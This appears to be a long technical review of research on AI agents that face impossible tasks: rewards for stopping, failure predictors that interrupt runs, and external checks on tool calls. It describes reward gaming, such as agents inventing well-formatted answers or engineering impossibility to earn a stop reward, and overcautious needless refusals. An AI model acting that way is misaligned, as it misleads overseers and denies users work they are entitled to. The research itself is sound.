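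Lv and colleagues largely fixed this by adding imitation-training examples in which the agent refused after an unrecoverable error. Training on these together with examples of other disruptions raised the refusal rate to between 97.8% and 99.6%. Training only on examples of recovering from errors raised it to just 1.7%, so an agent can learn to work around obstacles without learning when to give up.

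The researchers don't give a false stop rate for the improved agent. It got much better at tasks where an error message named a replacement tool, so it hadn't just learned to refuse after every error. But the impossible tasks in testing involved the same kind of fatal error as those in training, and an agent that stops after such errors may still carry on after a manager withdraws its permission.

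### Whether a trained self-model is out of date on arrival

Researchers can train a model to predict its own abilities by measuring what it can do and teaching it to predict the results. This training also changes the model, so its predictions might describe what it could do before training.

The Beijing experiment suggests how large this error could be. Reinforcement learning raised the model's completion rate on ordinary tasks from about 29% to 91%. If a developer had first taught the original model to predict a 29% success rate, then trained it to use the tools without changing that prediction, the prediction would be about 62 points too low. A prediction about stopping would also be wrong, because imitation training nearly eliminated the original model's refusals.

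Zeng, Assis and Wang tested for this problem on a smaller scale. They normally measured a model's behaviour only once, before training, because repeating the measurements takes a lot of compute. In a separate run, they repeated them at intervals during training, updated the correct answers to match, and found no significant difference. They also scored each trained model against its own behaviour after training, so the improvement can't just reflect better predictions about the old model.

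In this experiment, the self-model was therefore not badly out of date when training ended. But the training adjusted only a small set of added weights and rewarded predictions about behaviour, so the behaviour was unlikely to change much. The experiment didn't test training that makes an agent much more capable. A developer who trains both abilities and self-prediction should train the abilities first, or keep measuring the agent's behaviour throughout.

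Neither approach protects against changes after training, such as the loss of the refund tool. *The Confidence Dichotomy* did not test its calibration training against such changes either. A classifier that reads a model's activity has a similar weakness, because it learned from what the model could do when the classifier was trained.

A developer might get better results by varying the tools during training and giving the agent its current tool list and recent success rates. The agent could then learn to estimate its chance of success from the prompt instead of memorising it.

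### How rewards for completing tasks teach persistence

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for completing a task and nothing for failing or stopping. Even with a 1% chance of success, carrying on is worth 0.01 points on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the agent never has a reason to stop. The reward in the Beijing experiment worked much like this, with 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for the right format. An invented distance in the right format earned as much as an honest refusal, and might occasionally be correct.

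The same kind of reward can encourage unnecessary tool calls. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, trained models to solve maths problems with a tool that runs Python code. With a reward based only on the final answer, a 7B model went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8. The researchers explain this with a simple rule, which is that a call is worth making only if

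*P*(correct with the tool) − *P*(correct without it) > extra cost of the call / value of a correct answer

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a call deducts 0.05 points, the call is worth making only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. If there is no deduction for calls, any improvement is enough.

When the researchers deducted 0.05 points per call from the reward for a correct answer, the 7B model's average in later tests fell from 5.1 rounds to 1.7, while its accuracy fell by about one point. But the penalty applied only to correct answers, so an agent facing an impossible problem would lose the same amount whether it gave up after one call or sixteen. The reward would therefore do little to teach it to stop early.

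### What a reward for stopping needs

A reward can pay for correct stops too, but it must also penalise needless ones. Suppose completing a task earns 1 point and failing costs *f*. Stopping earns *s* if the agent would have failed and costs *w* if it would have succeeded. With a chance of success *p*, carrying on is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*f* on average and stopping is worth (1 − *p*)*s* − *pw*. The agent should carry on when

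*p* > (*f* + *s*) / (1 + *f* + *s* + *w*)

| Failure costs (*f*) | Correct stop earns (*s*) | Needless stop costs (*w*) | Carry on if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 29% |

The travel company can use the last column to choose its reward. If a failed refund is easy to undo but a needless refusal loses a customer, the company should penalise needless refusals heavily. It should also reward completed work, because Chen and colleagues found that rewarding only justified stopping was a mistake.

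The training tasks must also teach the agent to recognise which tasks are impossible. If every impossible task contains an error message and no feasible task does, the agent can earn full marks by refusing whenever it sees an error. The developer should therefore include matched pairs of tasks. For example, the refund tool could fail in both tasks, with the booking tool able to reverse the charge in one and no substitute available in the other. Some pairs should involve permissions or sold-out flights. The developer should also keep some kinds of obstacle out of training to test whether the agent can recognise new ones.

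If the feasibility labels come from a program like FeasiGen, which mislabels some feasible tasks, the reward will sometimes penalise an agent for finding a legitimate substitute. The developer should also base each label on the task's starting state, before the agent acts. Otherwise an agent could book the last seat for the wrong customer, declare the original request impossible and be rewarded for stopping.

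An agent trained on too many impossible tasks may stop too often on feasible ones. Suppose a certain warning is three times as common in impossible tasks as in feasible ones. If half the training tasks are impossible, a task with this warning has a 75% chance of being impossible, and stopping may well be right. If only 2% of real requests are impossible, the chance is about 6%, and an agent that still stops will turn down many requests it could have completed. The developer can make impossible tasks common early in training to give the agent enough examples, but should then bring the mixture closer to real requests and measure the false stop rate on real requests.

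## Trials of failure predictors during execution

A developer can train a second model to predict from the first part of a run whether an agent will fail, instead of training the agent to judge its own chances. The surrounding software can then stop the run or correct the agent. Stopping runs has reduced computing by a fair amount, but correcting an agent partway through has often done more harm than good, even when the predictions looked very accurate.

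### How a failure predictor works

Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStop*, built a simple predictor for agents that run on a laptop.

1. Let the agent attempt many tasks, and record each run and its outcome.
2. Summarise the run so far in a few numbers, such as how much the agent wrote, how improbable its least likely words were, and how much each step repeated the one before.
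3. Train a classifier to predict the outcome from these numbers.
4. Stop a new run if its predicted chance of failure is above a chosen threshold.

Other predictors use richer evidence. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict failure from the task and the agent's last eight steps. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the agent's internal activity in *Doomed from the Start*. After an alarm, the software can stop the run, add a warning to the prompt, undo the last action (a *rollback*) or restart the task.

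Every threshold interrupts some runs that would have succeeded, and repeated checks interrupt more of them. Ruan and colleagues point out that if two checks each let through 98% of successful runs, together they may let through only 96%. With six such checks, the figure could fall to 88%.

### The Intervention Paradox

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a predictor on agents' attempts at two sets of questions, HotPotQA and the harder GAIA. Its AUROC was 0.94 on questions it had not seen. They then let the predictor interrupt three agents up to three times per task, whenever its predicted chance of failure was above 60%. An interruption either rolled back the latest action or added a warning. They tried both kinds with and without recalibrating the predictor, and the table gives the best of the four results.

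| Tasks | Agent's model | Success alone | Best success with interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% |
| GAIA | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (household jobs) | Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
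| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

MiniMax lost 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA. Interruptions helped only on the household jobs, where the agents nearly always failed anyway.

To see why, compare the same tasks with and without interruptions. These are the results from one round of 100 HotPotQA questions with Qwen3-8B:

| | Fails with interruptions | Succeeds with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
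| **Fails alone** | 35 | 7 |
| **Succeeds alone** | 11 | 47 |

The interruptions rescued 7 runs and ruined 11, for a net loss of 4 points. Three rates describe the table:

- *p* is the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, here 42%.
- *r* is the share of those failures that interruptions rescue, here 7/42 or 17%.
- *d* is the share of successes that interruptions ruin, here 11/58 or 19%.

The success rate therefore changes by

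*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

This is positive when *pr* is greater than *d* − *pd*. Moving *pd* to the other side gives *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, so interruptions help only if

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

For these questions the threshold is about 53%, and the agent failed only 42% of them.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring the three rates in a small pilot before switching a monitor on. In their pilot of 50 household tasks, *p* was 0.89, *r* was 0.12 and *d* was 0.56. Interruptions should help because *p* was above the threshold of 0.56/0.68, or about 82%. The expected gain was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points.

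The best method in the pilot gained 4.7 points, but this doesn't test the formula, because the rates and the gain came from the same runs. The full set of 202 tasks was a better test. Qwen3-8B failed 94% of them, and with the pilot's values of *r* and *d* the formula would have predicted a gain of about 8 points. The best method did improve on the full set, as predicted, but by only 2.8 points.

The pilot's estimate of *d* is also uncertain, because the agent had few successes that could be turned into failures. If each task ran three times, 56% would mean that about 9 of 16 successes became failures, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

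A pilot result can also become outdated. Suppose a company uses this monitor on an agent that fails 89% of its tasks, then upgrades to a model that fails 40%. If *r* and *d* stay the same, the monitor will go from adding 4.5 points to subtracting about 29. The company should therefore repeat the pilot after any change to the model or its tools.

### Why good forecasts led to bad results

On the question sets, the interruptions ruined only runs in which the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. In one case, the agent immediately identified which star of *Roseanne* was in *Scream 2*, but the predictor raised an alarm, so the agent started searching. The searches set off more alarms until the agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax left 46.1% of HotPotQA questions unanswered with interruptions, compared with 3.3% without them.

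Waiting longer before interrupting only partly helps. With Qwen3-8B on HotPotQA, allowing rollbacks only after step five gave 53% success, compared with 51% at the predictor's usual threshold and 57% without interruptions. Random rollbacks at about the same rate as the predictor's gave 49%, so the forecasts added very little. On the household jobs, allowing only late interruptions eliminated the gain.

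Better forecasts would not have solved the problem either. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor, which interrupted only failing runs, would add just 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA, while running each task twice and always choosing the better answer would add 7 to 11. The second estimate assumes a perfect judge of the answers, but Li and colleagues found a similar advantage using agents' own confidence estimates. Restarting after a finished run with low confidence was more accurate than pausing to reflect during the run, for a comparable number of steps.

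The paper's explanation of why the agents differed so much is less well supported. It attributes the gap to differences in *r* and *d*, but its combined totals for the two question sets show more rescued runs than ruined ones for Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.7, which would have raised their success rates. The condition for benefit doesn't depend on those totals because it follows from arithmetic.

How often a rescue works also depends on what went wrong. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) reports that feedback rescued 23.4% of failures that the agent could see, act on and fix locally, compared with 9.5% where the record showed no visible failure. If the refund tool is gone and nothing can replace it, no warning can rescue the task, so *r* is zero.

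### Hard tasks and bad runs

A predictor can get a high AUROC without using any information from the run itself. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent succeeded on nine attempts at the first task and one attempt at the second. A predictor could ignore the runs, give every attempt at the first task a 10% chance of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% chance, and still get a high AUROC.

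Ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The predictor correctly ranks the 81 pairs that combine a failure on the hard task with a success on the easy one. In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. The predictor misranks the last pair, a failure on the easy task and a success on the hard one. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, even though the predictor does no better than chance within either task.

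This matters because a *pooled* AUROC, which mixes runs from many tasks, consists almost entirely of comparisons between different tasks. In two of the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues checked, such comparisons made up more than 99.93% of the total. They therefore also calculated AUROC within each task, comparing only runs by the same model. These are results for about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama models:

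| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The task's failure rate, ignoring the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| The first 5 turns of the run | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| The first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Across the collections, early monitors mostly had a within-task AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55. Classifiers that read the agent's internal activity did no better, averaging about 0.51. Predictions were more accurate later in a run and for weaker agents. Among 17 models in another collection, within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest, so failure may become harder to spot early as agents improve.

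Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, separated out a third cause of failure, the model's ability. They used runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per model at each software problem. A score based only on how many other models failed a problem had a pooled AUROC of 0.92, while predictors based on the run itself reached about 0.62.

Among runs of the same problem, the predictors scored 0.60 to 0.61, while a prediction based only on which model produced the run scored 0.72. When a weaker model succeeded and a stronger one failed, the predictors ranked the two runs correctly only about 42% of the time, apparently because they had learned to recognise the weaker models. Once Shi and Assunção accounted for the problem and the model, reading the run did not measurably improve prediction. Their predictors were simplified versions of Wang and colleagues'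 design and couldn't see the task description, so a better predictor might find more useful information in the run.

### What each kind of prediction is good for

A predictor that recognises hard tasks can help decide, before the agent acts, whether to attempt a task, give it to a stronger model or pass it to a person. A missing tool is an extreme case because it makes every attempt fail. A feasibility check that detects the missing tool would score 0.5 within the task but still be valuable.

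A predictor used to decide whether to retry must detect bad runs, not just hard tasks. Shi and Assunção illustrate this with an imaginary agent that succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. Given 50 of each, it fails about 45 hard tasks and 5 easy ones. Retrying the 45 hard tasks would fix 4.5 on average, the same number as retrying the 5 easy ones. A predictor that flags only hard tasks therefore makes the agent retry the failures it is least likely to fix.

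Bad runs are common enough to be worth detecting. Shi and Assunção studied repeated attempts by two older Llama models and attributed 42% of the variation in outcomes to differences between runs of the same model on the same problem.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to compare using predictions to select tasks with using them to stop runs early. With 2 million tokens, choosing tasks by their likely success and cost solved 162 of 500 tasks, while taking them in order solved 53. In a separate test, adding an early monitor to task selection made no significant difference. The monitor would have needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 for stopping runs to increase the number of tasks solved. However, the selection method used each task's average cost and how often another model had solved it, information an ordinary company would not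 have.

### What early stopping saves

A monitor that can only stop runs cannot raise their success rate. It is useful only if it saves resources or prevents harm. Recognising hard tasks may be enough to save resources, although a check before the run would save more.

To make benchmarks cheaper, *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops a run early when it can confidently predict success or failure, then records the prediction as the result.

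| Study | Saving | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | 15–20% of the energy wasted on failed runs | under 5% of successes |
| Wang and colleagues | 14.6–20.4% of tokens | about 5% of successes |
| Ruan and colleagues | 24.7–60.2% of generated tokens | about 10% of successes |
| Shi, Sun and colleagues | 13–26% of steps | scores moved by about 1–2 points |

EarlyEval would save less in deployment, because a customer still needs the agent to finish a task that is going well. On SWE-bench Verified, stopping likely failures accounted for 15.4 of the 26 points saved. Ruan and colleagues reported larger savings, but they tested small models in a crafting game and a simulated shop.

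One of Wang and colleagues' agents would normally succeed in 666 of 1,000 runs. The monitor would stop about 102 failing runs and 32 that would have succeeded, saving 20.4% of the tokens. The number of tokens used per success would fall by about 16%. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4% of the tokens, more than half as much as the monitor, without a trained predictor.

Predictors can also become outdated when the scaffolding changes. Shi, Sun and colleagues tested EarlyEval on command-line tasks after leaving either the agent's model or its scaffolding out of the training data. At the same threshold, it saved 35.4% of steps with an unfamiliar model but only 17.7% with unfamiliar scaffolding. The share of its success predictions that were correct also fell, from 81.8% to 69.0%. Its failure predictions stayed accurate, but it made fewer of them.

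### Restarting without losing the work

Restarting an agent can raise the success rate if useful work is kept. After an alarm, Wang and colleagues restarted the same agent without its earlier conversation but let it inspect and reuse the code changes from the stopped run. With a threshold that flagged about a quarter of successful runs, the success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting from scratch gave a rate of 66.8%.

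The condition for benefit explains the difference. In 1,000 runs, the monitor would raise 388 alarms, 228 for failing runs and 160 for successful ones.

| Restart | Failures rescued | Successes ruined | Net gain | Agent must fail more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With earlier changes | 66 | 14 | 52 | 10% of tasks |
| From scratch | 46 | 44 | 2 | 32% of tasks |

On its own, the agent failed 33.4% of its tasks, so restarting from scratch rescued barely more runs than it spoiled. Keeping the changes rescued more runs, but its larger effect was to make false alarms much less harmful. This approach used 43.8% more tokens than running each task once. Wang and colleagues tested it on only 100 tasks, running each five times.

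Warnings had mixed effects here too, as advice from a stronger model raised a weaker agent's success rate by 4.2 percentage points but lowered a stronger agent's by 3.2.

### Telling an agent that it may quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested selective quitting, which needs no trained predictor. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks in which a vague instruction could lead to harm. In one, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With an ordinary prompt, the agent picked the first address. When the prompt mentioned that the agent could quit, the agent noticed the ambiguity but sent the Bitcoin anyway. When the prompt listed situations in which the agent must quit, the agent stopped and asked which address to use.

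On a scale from 0 to 3, the explicit rules raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered average helpfulness by only 0.03. Mentioning the option to quit, without the rules, raised safety by 0.17. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became slightly less safe. Some models lost much more helpfulness than the average, including GPT-4o, whose score fell by 0.31.

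Quitting probably reduced helpfulness only slightly because most of the agents already weren't very helpful on these tasks, typically scoring about 1 out of 3. Every task also contained a risk, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would stop unnecessarily on ordinary requests. A single language model assigned all the scores. The travel company could try such a prompt without collecting any past runs, but it should count how many straightforward refunds the agent starts to refuse.

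## Trials of checks made outside the model

A failure predictor estimates whether a task is feasible from patterns in past runs, but ordinary software can look up many of the facts that determine this. For example, a database records whether a seat is free, and a settings file lists the tools an agent may use. The software can check these records just before each action and block the action if a requirement isn't met, regardless of the model's own assessment.

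Software can also catch changes that the model cannot see. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, had six models propose operations, such as restarting a failed job or granting someone a role, using records that were often out of date by the time the operation ran. The models' stated confidence was about as useful as guessing, with an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.57.

*StateMirror* (2026) describes a check of this kind for coding agents. Each tool call depends on conditions in the workspace, such as a file existing or a package being available, and counts as hallucinated if any of them is not met. But software can test only the conditions that somebody has stated, and stating them for hundreds of tools takes a lot of work.

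### Learning what each tool needs

A *tool contract* is a machine-readable statement of a tool's preconditions, effects and risks. Most tools lack one, because the usual description covers how to format a call but not when the call makes sense. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) automated the writing of contracts.

1. A language model reads a tool's name, description, input format and documentation, along with records of past runs, and drafts a contract.
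2. A program translates the draft into a fixed vocabulary, so that different phrases for the same fact become one term, and rejects drafts that are malformed.
3. At each step of a task, a filter compares the contracts with the current state and the goal, and hides every tool that can't help yet.

In the refund case, the filter would hide the refund tool until the agent had looked up the order. It would then hide the look-up tool, because a second look-up would add no new information.

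The run records show what a tool changes, because each one includes the state before and after the call. For example, a calendar search was documented as returning a list of events. The next tool needed an event's identifier, which a contract based on that documentation didn't list as an effect. With the best contracts written from documentation alone, the filter showed the right tool at 84.1% of steps and no tool at all at 7.8%. An operator who took an empty tool list as proof that a task was impossible would have stopped on feasible tasks. With run records, the filter showed the right tool at every step.

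Babu and Iyer then gave four models 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files, with a collection of 100 tools.

| Tools shown to the agent | Visible per step | Success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 77.5% | 26,172 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 62.0% | 4,482 |
| Filtered with hand-made contracts | 1 | 99.0% | 2,532 |
| Filtered with learned contracts | 1 | 98.0% | 2,528 |

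Learned contracts worked almost as well as hand-made ones, although the best learned set exactly matched the hand-made contracts for only 77% of tools. An agent that sees one tool at a time has little to decide, so these results mostly measure how well the filter plans.

The run records also came mainly from correct solutions to tasks like the benchmark's, which probably made the contracts look better than they would in ordinary use. Successful runs can show a tool's effects, but only failures reveal a precondition that the documentation leaves out.

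Babu and Iyer suggest refreshing contracts automatically as tools change, but they haven't tested this. The tools in their trial were synthetic, returned prepared answers and never changed. In a real collection of tools, an outdated contract could hide a tool that works or show one that no longer does.

### Turning written rules into logic

Companies also have rules about when an agent may use a tool, usually written in prose. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) translates such rules into logic and tests every tool call against them before it runs. The test uses a *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once.

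Suppose the travel company requires a manager's approval for refunds above $200. In logic, this becomes

allowed if and only if (amount ≤ 200 or approved)

The agent proposes a refund of $350 that nobody has approved. The software gives the solver the rule, the facts "amount = 350" and "approved = false", and the statement "allowed = true". These can't all be true, so the software blocks the refund. It also sends the agent the conflicting statements, which show that the refund needs approval. If a manager then approves the refund, the same call will pass.

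A small mistake in the translation can make the check useless. Suppose a rule caps refunds at $200. Translating it as "if the amount is at most $200, the refund is allowed" does not forbid larger refunds, so the solver can treat a $350 refund as allowed. Winston and colleagues found this kind of error when they used an automated tool to translate an airline's rules. The translation permitted cancellations within 24 hours of booking without forbidding later ones, and a person had to correct it.

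The facts can also be wrong, because in this system a language model reads the conversation and fills in values such as "approved". If it records a customer's remark as a manager's approval, the solver will draw valid conclusions from a false fact. The company could avoid this by reading approvals from its own records.

Winston and colleagues tested the checker on 50 airline tasks from tau2-bench, running each four times. The share of the agent's data-changing calls that were invalid fell from about half without the checker to 29% with it, but the agent also made slightly fewer valid changes. Some of that drop may have come from the checker blocking valid calls, or from the agent giving up after a block, since it had only three chances to revise its plan.

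Overall success was slightly higher with the checker, and the agent was more consistent. Its success rate was 26% lower when it had to succeed on all four runs of a task rather than on one, compared with 40% lower without the checker. The remaining invalid calls show how much a rule checker can miss, since an agent can follow every refund rule and still refund the wrong order.

### How long a check stays true

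Suppose the agent finds one seat left on Friday's flight and spends ten seconds planning before it books. The risk that another customer buys the seat in those ten seconds depends on how fast seats sell.

If changes arrive at random, once every *m* seconds on average, the chance of at least one change during a gap of *t* seconds is

1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

If a last seat sells after ten minutes on average, a ten-second gap between checking and booking gives a 1.7% chance of losing it, or about 165 failures in 10,000 bookings. Cutting the gap to 0.13 seconds would reduce this to about two failures. Slow changes can also matter if the gap is long. A permission that changes once a month on average has about a 3% chance of changing within a day after the agent reads it.

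Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built TOCTOU-Bench to study this problem. (TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use".) It contains 66 office, banking and travel tasks, and in 56 of them the agent reads something that could change before the agent relies on it. They tried three remedies:

- rewriting the user's request to encourage a fresh check, which reduced the number of plans with a gap from 55 to 53;
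- a monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls, which found 25% of the risky sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans;
- combining a risky pair of tools into one, which removed the model's thinking time between the two calls.

With all three together, the share of completed runs containing a gap fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of only about three runs. The combined tools had a clearer effect, shortening the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, though another customer can still buy a seat in that time.

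Web pages often change while an agent is planning. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. In one case, the user wanted a ticket for at most $600. The page showed $500 when the agent looked, but the price rose to $700 while the agent was planning, and it bought the ticket anyway. All ten agents made this mistake. Three avoided errors when the page layout shifted, because they selected buttons by identity instead of screen position, but this didn't help when a price or stock level changed.

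Jiang and colleagues then added a re-check to one agent. Software recorded changes to the page during planning and checked the record just before each action. If anything relevant had changed, it cancelled the action and alerted the user. The agent had previously gone wrong in all 14 cases. With the re-check, it went wrong in none of them in ten runs of each. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's prompt made no measurable difference. The re-check left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between check and action, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning.

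The trial counted wrong actions, not completed tasks, so an agent that stopped after every change would also have had a perfect score. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can stop the agent unnecessarily.

### Re-checking, combining and undoing

To avoid needless stops, the software has to recognize which changes matter. Zheng and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on a real database. They used 16 kinds of operation and had another program change the data between the check and the action. Half of these changes, such as a withdrawn permission, made the operation unsafe, and half, such as a new audit entry, were harmless.

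| Method | Unsafe changes missed | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|---|
| Check first, then act separately | 100% | 0% |
| Act only if the record's version number is the same | 0% | 80% |
| Act only if the listed conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |
| Lock the record, check it, act, then unlock it | 0% | 0% |
| Check permission in another system, then act only if the other conditions hold | 20% | 0% |

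A version number goes up whenever anyone changes the record, so it doesn't show whether the change was a withdrawn permission or an audit entry. Testing the listed conditions as part of the action distinguishes the two. In the last row, every failure came from a permission that someone withdrew after the other system had confirmed it.

The separate check did so badly because the researchers timed every change to fall between the check and the action. When changes arrived at random and the software checked immediately before acting, at most 0.2% of attempts were unsafe. Checking again just before acting may therefore be good enough for a calendar entry, though perhaps not for a large payment.

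A check also has to get its reference values from a reliable source. When the version number came from the model's own request instead of the software's record, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes. In 43.7% of its requests, one model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version.

Combining the check and the action closes the gap completely, but the tool has to support it. The travel company can do this for refunds if it controls the payment database, but for the flight it depends on the airline. If the airline's system prevents the same seat from being sold twice, the booking call already checks availability, and the agent doesn't need a separate check just before it. But the airline doesn't know the customer's price limit, so the agent would need a call such as "book this seat if it costs at most $600".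 Jiang and colleagues propose a similar feature for browsers, which would carry out a click only if a stated condition still held. A temporary hold on a seat works like the lock in the table, giving the agent time to think while other customers wait.

A different approach is to act first and undo the action if it turns out to be wrong. *TomasuLLM* (2026) runs tool calls early in an isolated copy of the workspace. It applies a call's results to the real workspace only if the files the call read have not changed. Otherwise, it runs the call again. This suits file edits, but not actions that can't be undone, such as emailing a customer.

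When only some steps are reversible, the agent should normally take those first. If the new seat has free cancellation, the agent can book it, try the refund, and cancel the booking if the refund fails. Acting without checking makes sense when the expected cost of undoing mistakes is lower than the cost of checking. If 2% of bookings fail and each cancellation costs $5, undoing mistakes costs an average of 10 cents per booking, so a 20-cent check isn't worth making.

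To undo an action, an agent must know whether it happened. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a check after each action that returns true, false or unknown. "Unknown" matters when a refund request times out, because the payment may have gone through without appearing in the records yet. An agent that treats "unknown" as "false" may pay the customer twice.

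The agent also needs to know why the software blocked an action, or it may keep trying. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models on a blocked action that was not safe to retry. When the error message contained only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models retried 48.2% of the time. When it contained the failed condition and its current value, they retried 1.6% of the time. The database would have blocked these retries too, but a clear explanation saves the agent unnecessary work.

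### Repairing calls after an interface changes

An external check can sometimes help fix a call instead of blocking it. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested this in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* after renaming parameters, adding outdated examples to tool descriptions and adding similar tools. A validator compared each call with the current tool definition. If the call had a missing field or another formal error, the model received a list of the errors and one chance to correct them. If the model hadn't named a tool, it first had to choose one.

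| Qwen3.5-9B after the changes | 300 dialogue tasks | 200 single-call tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Without repair | 71.7% | 58.0% |
| With validation and repair | 81.3% | 80.5% |

In separate runs, asking the model to try again without specific error messages raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points, so the messages themselves helped. Most of the gain came from fixing calls that the changes had broken, and the rest from fixing mistakes the model had made before the changes. Repair broke none of the calls that were already correct.

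The benefit of repair depended on the model. Llama-4-Scout often failed to name any tool, and repair raised its accuracy only from 63.5% to 66.5%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was already 84.0% after the changes, and repair raised it to 86.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

When Chattopadhyay and colleagues made each change separately on the dialogue tasks, renaming parameters reduced accuracy by less than one point and altering descriptions reduced it by about one. Adding a similar tool reduced it by nearly five. Ke and colleagues also found that agents performed worse as their tool catalogues grew. Kim and colleagues saw far larger losses from a change in call format, but their agents had been trained on the old tools, while Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave general models the current definitions.

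A validator can't detect a call that has the right form but the wrong content. After the changes, 22 of the 85 wrong calls on the dialogue tasks passed validation, as did 11 of the 84 on the single-call tasks. If the refund tool switches from dollars to cents, a call to refund "40" still passes, but the customer receives 40 cents.

### Repairs that pass their tests

A company may also have to repair the programs behind its tools when the software they depend on changes. Some changes cause an obvious error, while others only alter the result. For example, a newer version of Python adds decimal numbers more accurately, so a total may no longer match the one in an old ledger. An agent that only checks whether such a tool exists and responds will conclude that it works.

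In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied tests used to decide whether a repaired program is ready for use. They built 73 tasks, mostly from documented changes to Python, Node.js and SQLite, each with a fixed set of possible repairs. They ran every repair on hidden inputs to find which were wrong.

Tests with typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input that triggered the change described in the release notes reduced this to 6.5%, without rejecting more of the correct repairs. For example, if an update changes how the refund program rounds half a cent, a test can split a $20.25 refund equally between two cards, which makes each share $10.125. A $40 refund can't reveal a bad repair, because its result is the same before and after the update.

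The 41.0% applies only to that menu of repairs, and the figure fell to 27.8% with a larger menu. In a more realistic trial, three models wrote entire programs. The table includes only wrong programs that ran without an error on the typical input.

| Model | Wrong programs | Accepted with typical inputs | Accepted after adding the release-note input |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% |
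| Qwen3.6-35B | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-luna made the fewest mistakes, but the better test still accepted nearly half of them. That share is uncertain because there were only 23 mistakes, from a few kinds of change, but it suggests that a stronger model's errors may be harder to catch even when they are rarer.

A language model can write the test inputs. In the menu trial, GPT-5.6-luna read the release notes without seeing the repaired program and wrote up to three inputs per task. These inputs reduced the share of wrong repairs accepted to 7.0%. The researchers also asked the model to mark inputs for which the old result no longer applied. Removing those inputs raised the share to 15.7%, because many of them revealed the change.

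Models were less reliable at predicting the correct results. The tests that gpt-oss-20b wrote for its own programs rejected 65% of the correct programs because the model got the expected answers wrong. Chen and colleagues ran the old program on the old software and used its output as the expected answer. The travel company could do the same by keeping a working copy of the old refund program until the new one has passed its tests. This works only for results that should stay the same after the update.

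### Unstated conditions and the agent's ability

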